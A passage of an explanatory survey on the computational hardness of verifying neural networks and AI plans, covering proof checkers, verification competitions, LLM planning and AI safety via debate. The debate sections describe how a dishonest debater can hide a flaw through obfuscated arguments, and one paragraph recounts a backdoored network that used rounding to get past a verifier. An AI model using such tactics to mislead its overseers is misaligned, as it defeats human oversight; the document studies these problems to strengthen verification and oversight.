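For the image classifiers, checking an untrimmed proof took longer than solving the problem. Checking takes little computation relative to the length of the proof, but that helps only if the proof is reasonably short.

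### How small the trusted checker is

Marabou's checker goes through the proof tree, confirms that each split covers both possibilities, applies a fixed list of rules to the lemmas and computes weighted sums. It contains no linear programming solver, no rules for choosing splits and no division. But it is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic, so it could still accept an invalid proof.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its central step is sound, meaning that if the multipliers give a contradiction, the linear constraints have no solution. For the rest of the program, such as the handling of splits, they proved only some of the properties needed. The new checker is also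 slower than the original. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in Lean, treating outside verifiers as untrusted and checking their results with a small program.

Even a perfect checker confirms only that the network meets the given specification. If the engineer specified the wrong range of inputs, the proof will be valid but of little use.

### A proved lower bound on proof length

Proving that every proof system requires long proofs for some safe systems would show that NP differs from coNP, which nobody has done. Researchers have proved such results for particular proof systems. The best known is for resolution, the rule for combining clauses that most satisfiability solvers rely on.

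Suppose an auditor wants to prove that eleven robots can't park in ten bays without sharing. She writes a formula with 110 variables, one for each pairing of a robot with a bay. Eleven clauses require each robot to be in some bay, and 550 more forbid any two robots from being in the same bay. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, by the pigeonhole principle, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for n + 1 robots and n bays, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability has length exponential in n.

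A solver that uses only resolution produces a resolution proof whenever it returns "unsatisfiable", so its running time is at least the length of the shortest such proof. Better rules for choosing the next step can't reduce the running time below that length, whether a programmer writes them or a neural network learns them. Haken's theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

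A different proof system can avoid the problem. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the robots' clauses add up to at least 11, but the bays' clauses imply, after some rounding steps, that the same sum is at most 10. This way of reasoning with inequalities, called cutting planes, needs only a polynomial number of steps here. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997 that it needs more than a polynomial number for some other formulas. Verifiers have the same weakness, as the earlier network with 30 pairs of identical units showed.

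### AI systems as proof finders

Software developers can use languages and tools that check proofs about programs. In Dafny and in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, a programmer states what a function must achieve and adds hints, such as loop invariants. An automatic solver then tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the programmer usually has to supply much more of the proof.

DafnyBench consists of 782 Dafny programs with their specifications, and the task is to add the missing hints. Claude 3 Opus solved 68% when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

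Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. The Vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 such problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results in which 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean were solved by at least one of the tested models. GPT-5 was the best single model in Verus and Lean, with 30.9% and 17.9%. The tested models are from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that models working in Verus often get stuck on syntax, while in Lean they often cite theorems that don't exist.

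A verified program can still be a bad one. On a set of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems, AxDafny verified 52 solutions, but only 6 of them passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The proofs covered the programs' answers, not their speed, though translation into Python, a slow language, may account for some of the failures. A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order, and not that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for requirements that are trivially true and for commands that skip the proof.

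### Why learned search suits the problem

Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most m steps is in NP if m is written in unary (as m marks), because a proposed proof can be checked in polynomial time. The problem is NP-complete for ordinary proof systems. Kurt Gödel asked in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length if one exists.

Learned search can work well for finding proofs because its mistakes only waste time. A language model may propose invalid proofs, but a sound checker rejects them, so the combined system is still sound. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 50 possibilities at each. Blind search would have about 10³⁴ sequences to try. A model that picks the right step 80% of the time would complete the proof in about one attempt in 87. For a proof of 200 steps, the same model would need more than 10¹⁹ attempts, unless it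 can break the proof into lemmas and prove them separately.

The model's 80% success rate depends on the theorems resembling those it learned from. Statements that encode hard 3-SAT formulas may not resemble them, so success on benchmarks doesn't change the worst case. And when the model fails to find a proof, one may still exist.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A verifier can check much more by asking questions than by reading a written proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

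For example, a prover claims that the formula (p or q) has three satisfying assignments. The verifier rewrites the formula as f(p, q) = p + q − pq, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The prover adds up f over both values of q, leaves p open and sends the result, p + 1. The verifier checks that its values at p = 0 and p = 1 add up to 3.
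2. The verifier picks a random number for p, say 5. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 6, and sends f(5, q) = 5 − 4q. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random number for q, say 7, and computes f(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 itself. The prover's expression gives 5 − 28 = −23, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had claimed four assignments, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line differs from the true one at the verifier's random number with probability at least 100/101. If it does, the prover has another false claim to defend in the next step, and the verifier checks the last claim directly. With a larger prime in place of 101, the chance that the false claim goes undetected is negligible.

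The method works for any number of variables, with one round for each. A short conversation can therefore show that a formula has no satisfying assignments, a fact for which nobody knows a short written proof. Adi Shamir built on this method in 1990 to show that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. A strong prover could convince a weak auditor that an agent has no plan that reaches a forbidden state, even if every ordinary proof is too long to read. But an honest prover may need exponential time to compute its answers.

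### Debate between AI systems

Shamir's method requires the verifier to evaluate the formula at values like 5 and 7, which are neither true nor false. The verifier can't do this when the claim depends on human judgement, because a person can only answer actual questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that interactive proofs no longer cover PSPACE when a computation can consult a black box such as a human judge.

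*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. It showed that with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A judge who hears only one side can settle only questions in NP.

Suppose one debater claims that a system will be in a certain state after 2⁴⁰ steps. It must name the state halfway through. The other debater picks the half it thinks contains a mistake, and the first must name the state at the midpoint of that half. After 40 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it. To win, the honest debater must know the system's true state at every midpoint. For the 40-switch counter this is easy, since the state after t steps is t in binary. In general, it may require simulating all 2⁴⁰ steps, which is possible in the theorem because it assumes the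 debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem also assumes that the judge decides the last step correctly.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s gates can answer a question, the judge of a debate on that question needs to read at most about log₂ s + 3 bits of the transcript. For a circuit of a billion gates, that is about 33 bits.

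Doubly efficient debate, from the 2023 paper, limits the honest debater to polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, a debater writes out its whole argument, the opponent points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs about as much time as carrying out the argument once.

The theorem holds under two main conditions. The argument must be short enough to write out, in steps that people could check if they had the time, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. If people's answers vary, the result must also not be too sensitive to small changes in how they answer. The number of human judgements is then constant, but it can be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even in a favourable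 case, although a more careful analysis could probably reduce this.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

A debater that doesn't write out its whole argument can hide a mistake. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Fast tests show that x is not prime, so both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false. But the honest debater can't tell which one without factoring x, and no efficient way to do that is known. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

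*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and bets that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one.

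In the example, Bob can give each range a 9/10 probability of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will usually pick a range where Bob is off by only 1/10, and she earns little.

An honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion in her argument. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, but the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the bound on that amount is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten.

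Alice's argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies still support the drug unless at least a quarter of those positive findings are wrong. An argument that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is much less stable. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct, so the protocol may reject true claims, but an honest Bob still wins on average against false ones.

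The guarantees weaken quickly as the debate gets longer. For an argument as stable as the drug example with ten levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only about one four-millionth of a point. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that for the result to be meaningful, which multiplies the computation he needs by more than 10¹³. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by redefining stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026, so few people can have checked it yet.

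Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They replace debate with a single prover for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, a prover has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. The honest prover needs only polynomial time. The restriction matters even for their own motivating example, a long legal contract, because one wrong clause can ruin a contract. Earlier work they cite proves that no single-prover method works for all computations that depend on a black box.

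### Designing systems that have short proofs

Designers can often choose a system that is easy to verify. For example, if a steering command must stay between −1 and 1, they can add a final step that replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. The proof is then one line long, however complicated the network is. It guarantees only that the command is in range, and the command may still be a bad one.

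Restricting a network's architecture can guarantee properties that are hard to check in general. Checking whether an arbitrary network is monotonic is coNP-complete, but if no weight is negative, the output can't fall when an input rises, and a checker only has to look at each weight once. However, such a network can compute only convex functions, so it can't represent a risk score that rises and then levels off.

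Training can also make proofs shorter. Fewer unstable units mean fewer splits, so engineers can penalize unstable units in the training objective. Kai Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 and made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to a larger speedup from setting many weights to zero. Other methods train the network so that the quick interval bounds are already tight enough to prove safety. These methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat, because training has to tighten the bounds as well as fit the data.

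For a controller that runs in a loop, the designer can look for a barrier function, which separates the states the system can reach from the forbidden ones. Suppose each step halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane and then adds a disturbance of at most 1 metre. If the distance is at most 2 metres, the next distance is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 metres. A car that starts within 2 metres of the centre therefore never reaches a wall 3 metres from it. Whether a system ever reaches a forbidden state is undecidable in general, but here a verifier can prove safety for any number of steps by checking only one.

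For complicated systems, engineers train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) points out that this network is also unverified, so a verifier still has to check it. Isac and colleagues included 12 such networks, with 65 to 198 ReLU units, in their 2025 tests. Marabou settled 11 and ran out of memory on the other one.

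## What verifiers and language models solve in practice

Verifiers now routinely solve instances with small barrier networks. At VNN-COMP 2026, the latest neural network verification competition, three tools solved all 12 such instances, proving six safe and finding violations in the other six. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues gives results for thousands of other instances, so it is a good measure of how well verifiers handle a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

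### How the competition works

The organisers supply every network and specification in a standard format and run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 200 images. Each instance has its own time limit, and the limits for a benchmark may total at most six hours, although the organisers let two benchmarks exceed this in 2026. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

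Thirteen tools took part. Participants could propose benchmarks, and a benchmark entered the main track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The team behind the winning tool proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks in that track, one of them with outside collaborators, and many teams tune their tools for particular benchmarks. The results therefore show what verifiers can do on problems their developers know well, and the tools may be less successful on a new kind of network.

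### Solve rates and network size

The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the main track. Nearly a third of the track's instances come from a single benchmark of very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. Vibecheck, in second place, solved 92% of all instances, and PyRAT, in third, solved 79%.

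The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks. The inputs column counts only inputs that the specification allows to vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
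| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

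The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network, VGG16, but only 62% for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input range itself into small pieces. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, such as multiplying activations.

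α,β-CROWN failed on 209 instances, and 190 of them come from five image-classification benchmarks. For three of these, including CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, the designers had removed images for which a quick bound already proved robustness. The solve rates for these benchmarks therefore understate how verifiers do on ordinary images.

One designer, Konstantin Kaulen, measured performance on ordinary images. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It solved 95% of them overall, but the unsolved share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the classifier. For the same network, some questions took under 10 seconds and others over 1,000, so the network's size and architecture don't determine the running time. Kaulen had trained these classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, and ordinary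 training would probably have left more questions unsolved.

### Easy and hard instances for verifiers

When Katz and colleagues first verified ACAS Xu networks, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the 116-second limit, proving 139 safe and finding violations in 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. The bound of about 10³⁸ regions for such a network is evidently a poor predictor of how much work a modern verifier does.

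Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a violation by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove safety with quick bounds, without splitting. It solved half of the ACAS Xu instances and 46% of the main track. It found 1,007 violations and proved 544 instances safe, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 instances safe. Most of the known violations in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, but most proofs of safety require a more elaborate method.

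The encoded 3-SAT formulas allow a direct comparison with the hardness proofs. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas and turned them into ReLU networks, using a construction inspired by that of Katz and colleagues. Four tools solved all 100 instances. This is compatible with NP-hardness because the formulas have at most 100 variables, and ordinary satisfiability solvers handle random formulas of that size in well under a second. Formulas with several hundred variables, close to the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable, would be much harder.

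Another benchmark consists of 45 instances involving traffic-sign classifiers that round their activations to −1 or 1. No tool proved any instance safe. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36, and the other nine remain unresolved.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track. The organisers' count combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it overstates how often tools called an unsafe network safe. Agate, an unfinished tool, received 955 penalties, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. Vibecheck and PyRAT received none.

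α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that its own team had proposed. The designers hid counterexamples in some of the 60 instances so that gradient search would be unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's gradient search found none, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. Because of the penalty, α,β-CROWN scored lower than Vibecheck on this benchmark despite solving six more instances.

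Other benchmarks are much worse at exposing unsound tools. The verifier ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer instances were safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. These results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that returned "safe" without reading the network would have received the same perfect score. The designers warn about this weakness.

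Proofs that a small program can check would settle such cases, and the organisers hope to require them eventually. These proofs are needed even more for tools whose code no person wrote. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, mostly with Opus 4.8. The tool's second place and clean record are impressive, but they don't prove its code is sound.

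### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model networks with real numbers, but the networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a genuine counterexample can fail the organisers' check by a tiny amount. In earlier years, the organisers therefore accepted inputs that violated the specification only when a small tolerance was allowed.

But a tolerance can make a safe instance count as unsafe. The two-unit network from the first section has a maximum output of 0.5, so it is safe if the output must stay below 0.50005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 0.5 counts as a counterexample because its output is above 0.49995. One tool could prove the network safe, another could submit this input, and both answers would be valid under the rules.

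Under the rule that Ladner and colleagues introduced in 2026, a counterexample must lie within the allowed input range exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and any tool that answered "safe" loses 150.
- If the output violates the specification only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns 10 points, but "safe" answers keep theirs.
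- In all other cases, the tool that submitted the counterexample loses 150 points.

The tolerance appears to have affected the results of a secondary benchmark on adaptive cruise control. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 safe, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 unsafe. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have contradicted each of the other two tools at least once, yet none of the three lost points. Most likely, a counterexample was accepted only because of the tolerance.

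The new rule cannot determine which answer is right in such a case. The organisers' own run also rounds its results, so another version of the software could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

Rounding can also make a verifier certify a network that is unsafe in use. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed this for a complete verifier that treated arithmetic as exact. It certified networks as robust within a set distance of certain images, but Jia and Rinard found altered images within that distance that the networks labeled differently. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor and very large weights. The weights caused rounding inside a complete verifier to erase a small but decisive term, so the verifier missed the backdoor.

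A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. PyRAT's developers claim that it handles floating-point errors soundly on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors. Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding error by asking for a proof of a slightly stricter limit than they need. For a network with moderate weights, a margin of 0.01 is usually far larger than the error. Reasoning exactly about rounded arithmetic would remove the need for a margin, but it can be even harder than reasoning about real numbers.

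### Progress since 2025 and the distance to frontier models

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed under the same scoring, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in 2026, so the overall solve rates for the two years would not be comparable. The organisers list benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year as an idea for future competitions.

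The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The frontier language model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion, about 4,900 times as many. Language models use the transformer architecture, and verifiers could settle only some of the problems about the vision transformers in the table. DeepSeek-R1 is almost nine million times the size of those transformers.

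With the sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies those lists. One such network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers rephrased each question in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. A proof covers everything inside the box, but another rephrasing could fall outside it.

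### Language models as planners

Until recently, language models failed at even small planning problems, and several researchers argued that they could not plan at all. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this with 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Each model got one attempt per task and could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor.

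In results that include models from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 had solved 20.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, so that words like "drive" or "truck" no longer gave a hint. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, but Gemini dropped to 231 solved tasks and GPT-5 to 152. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

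| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
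| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. Gemini solved more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with normal ones, so differences of a few tasks may be chance. Each of the two led in four domains, and a different choice of domains could reverse the order. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

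Memory of the original domains from training can't explain most of Gemini's success on the scrambled tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. Yet it solved seven fewer tasks after scrambling in each group.

GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift, and one invalid action would have made the whole plan fail. A model that independently gets each step right with probability 0.999 would complete a plan of that length only about 18% of the time.

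These scores don't measure performance on the hardest planning questions. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, which takes polynomial time, whereas finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Showing that a task has no plan also earned no credit. A classical planner can show this by searching every reachable state, but a language model's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists, so an auditor can't conclude from it that a forbidden state is unreachable.

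DeepSeek-R1 is also limited by its hardware requirements. It needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory and solved only 157 tasks, while the classical planners used 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds.

### How success falls with size and wording

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Blocksworld tasks described in English, with 5 to 100 blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the plans themselves, at most 20% were correct at 30 blocks. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3.1 Pro solving 34 of 45 tasks with up to 477 blocks. The Flash models are lighter versions and the prompts differed, so the decline in accuracy as tasks grow may depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Companies have released stronger models since both tests, so the best current scores are probably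 higher.

Language models did much better when they only had to translate the English description into a formal one for a classical planner. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. But the planner ran out of time on larger tasks, so Jiang and colleagues counted a perfect translation as a success on those. The score shows that translation scales well, but a planner still has to solve the translated problem.

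A short description can also specify a huge problem. It takes one sentence to describe the task of putting all the even-numbered blocks out of 10,000 into a single stack, but the formal version takes tens of thousands of lines. Models that planned directly solved almost none of the tasks described this compactly. The best models solved them all when they wrote a short Python program to generate the formal description, though a correct translation again counted as a success.

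Wording affects a language model's success even on small planning tasks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in Blocksworld tasks with solutions of at most 12 steps. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never declined to answer, so with all the names replaced, a user without a plan checker would have received an invalid plan more than half the time.

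### What the solved instances have in common

Verifiers seem to solve the instances where quick bounds leave little splitting to do. Few inputs, small permitted changes and training for verifiability all help keep units stable, which reduces splitting. The competition results don't include the number of unstable units per instance, so this explanation is based on how the tools work and which benchmarks they solved.

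The Relusplitter benchmark tests the explanation more directly, using networks rewritten so that stable units become unstable but the networks still compute the same functions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in difficulty for a given tool, much as two Blocksworld tasks that differ only in their names can for a language model.

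In planning, language models did best on problems that a short recipe can solve at any size. In Spanner, for example, the agent can pick up every tool on its way to the gate and then tighten the nuts, and Gemini solved all 45 tasks. Sokoban has no such recipe. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, and Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete. Gemini solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and the best classical planner solved about half.

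Worst-case complexity doesn't explain all the differences. Rovers also has a known procedure, in which the vehicles collect and transmit one item at a time, but Gemini solved only 16 tasks. Some Rovers tasks are very large, with plans of more than a thousand steps, and the model may have failed to track the details.

An auditor can estimate the length of a shortest plan before trying to find one. One standard method is to assume that actions never make a fact false, which makes the planning problem easier. Debnath and colleagues found that these estimates ranked tasks in nearly the same order as the true lengths of their shortest plans, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains. But they could check this only on tasks that a small exhaustive search had already solved, so the estimates may be less reliable on tasks too hard for such a search, where an auditor would need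 them most.

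## Whether hardness results limit what advanced AI can do

Ramez Naam, a science writer and former software engineer, has used complexity theory to argue that AI is unlikely to leap far past human intelligence. He wrote that interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing intelligence is probably one of them. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence the designer aims for, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the machine. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, quotes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and replies that the machine could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor.

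A broader argument holds that complexity will keep AI from becoming much more capable than people at any important task. It needs six premises:

1. The task is an instance of a problem that is hard in the worst case.
2. The instances that come up are hard ones.
3. Only an exact answer will do.
4. The solver must handle every instance of the problem.
5. The conjectures behind the hardness result, such as P ≠ NP, are true.
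6. The solver can't change the task.

Branwen disputes all of them, and most are easy to test on examples.

A task can resemble a hard problem without requiring a solution to it. In Go, deciding which player can force a win from a given position is PSPACE-hard when boards can be any size, and no human or machine can do it for most early positions on a 19 by 19 board. But a Go program only has to beat its opponent on that board, and programs have beaten the best human players since 2016.

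The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, but the instances that arise in practice are often manageable. Researchers have found the shortest trip for an instance with 85,900 cities, although the number of possible trips has more than 380,000 digits. Often an approximate answer is enough. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, Branwen cites a trip at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which would add less than 5 kilometres to a journey of 10,000 kilometres.

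A solver can gain speed by giving up generality, as in sorting. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least 18 million comparisons for some lists of a million items, and this bound doesn't depend on any conjecture. But a program that sorts a million exam marks from 0 to 100 can count how often each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order, without comparing any of them.

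The conjectures are probably the argument's safest premise. The Exponential Time Hypothesis may have been refuted, but the algorithms that would refute it are useless in practice, and P ≠ NP has not been refuted. The premise that the solver can't change the task is much weaker. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor, and intelligence agencies that can't break a cipher can hack the computer on which someone types the message.

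### Protein structure prediction

Naam said that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. A standard simplified model places the chain on a grid and divides the amino acids into those that avoid water and those that don't. The best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding amino acids that aren't neighbours in the chain. For a chain of four amino acids with a water-avoiding one at each end, the best fold is a square, because it brings the two ends together. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

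In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because several of the six premises fail for natural proteins. A protein has to fold quickly inside a cell, so evolution has tended to remove sequences whose shape would take a very long search to find. AlphaFold is also specialised, because it learned from more than 100,000 measured structures and compares each sequence with related ones from other species. Its predictions are approximate, and it doesn't prove that the predicted shape has the lowest energy.

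AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and we have no reason to expect it to work on the artificial chains in the hardness proofs. Its success is therefore weak evidence that AI can solve hard problems whose instances evolution hasn't selected, or that lack a large collection of solved examples.

### Small advantages with large effects

Branwen argues that an AI could have a large effect even if it solved only slightly larger problem instances than people can. He uses chess as an example. In 2016, the program Komodo had a rating of 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, even though neither player can play perfect chess. If no game is drawn, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Branwen also quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving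 NP-complete problems efficiently, since they would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.

Branwen's argument from constant factors is less convincing. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two solvers that face the same limit can differ greatly in speed. He infers that a well-engineered AI could handle inputs several times larger than its rivals. This is true for polynomial-time methods, but a solver that takes 2ⁿ steps gains only about ten variables from a thousandfold speedup. A large lead on such problems has to come from better heuristics or from avoiding the exact problem.

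How much a small advantage matters also depends on the task. A slightly better player wins most of the games in a contest, but a slightly more accurate weather forecast is only slightly more useful.

### Tasks that stay hard

One complexity theorist replied to Branwen that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that predicting chaotic systems may be one of them. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times more accurate. A faster computer can't supply those measurements, so the limit comes from missing information as well as from computation. Branwen cites John von Neumann's idea that we could control the unstable processes we can't predict. That may work for a chemical plant, but so far nobody can steer the weather on a large scale.

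Encryption is the clearest case, because its designers choose the instances to be hard. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investment firm's website, Adams (2026) argues that AI safety should learn from cryptography. He says nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas a hardness result applies to every solver, however clever. He therefore recommends that engineers who want barriers around AI build them from hard problems. He expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain AI systems as well. He also thinks fears of superintelligence are too difficult to falsify to justify extreme measures. He admits that he has no worked-out method for building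 such barriers.

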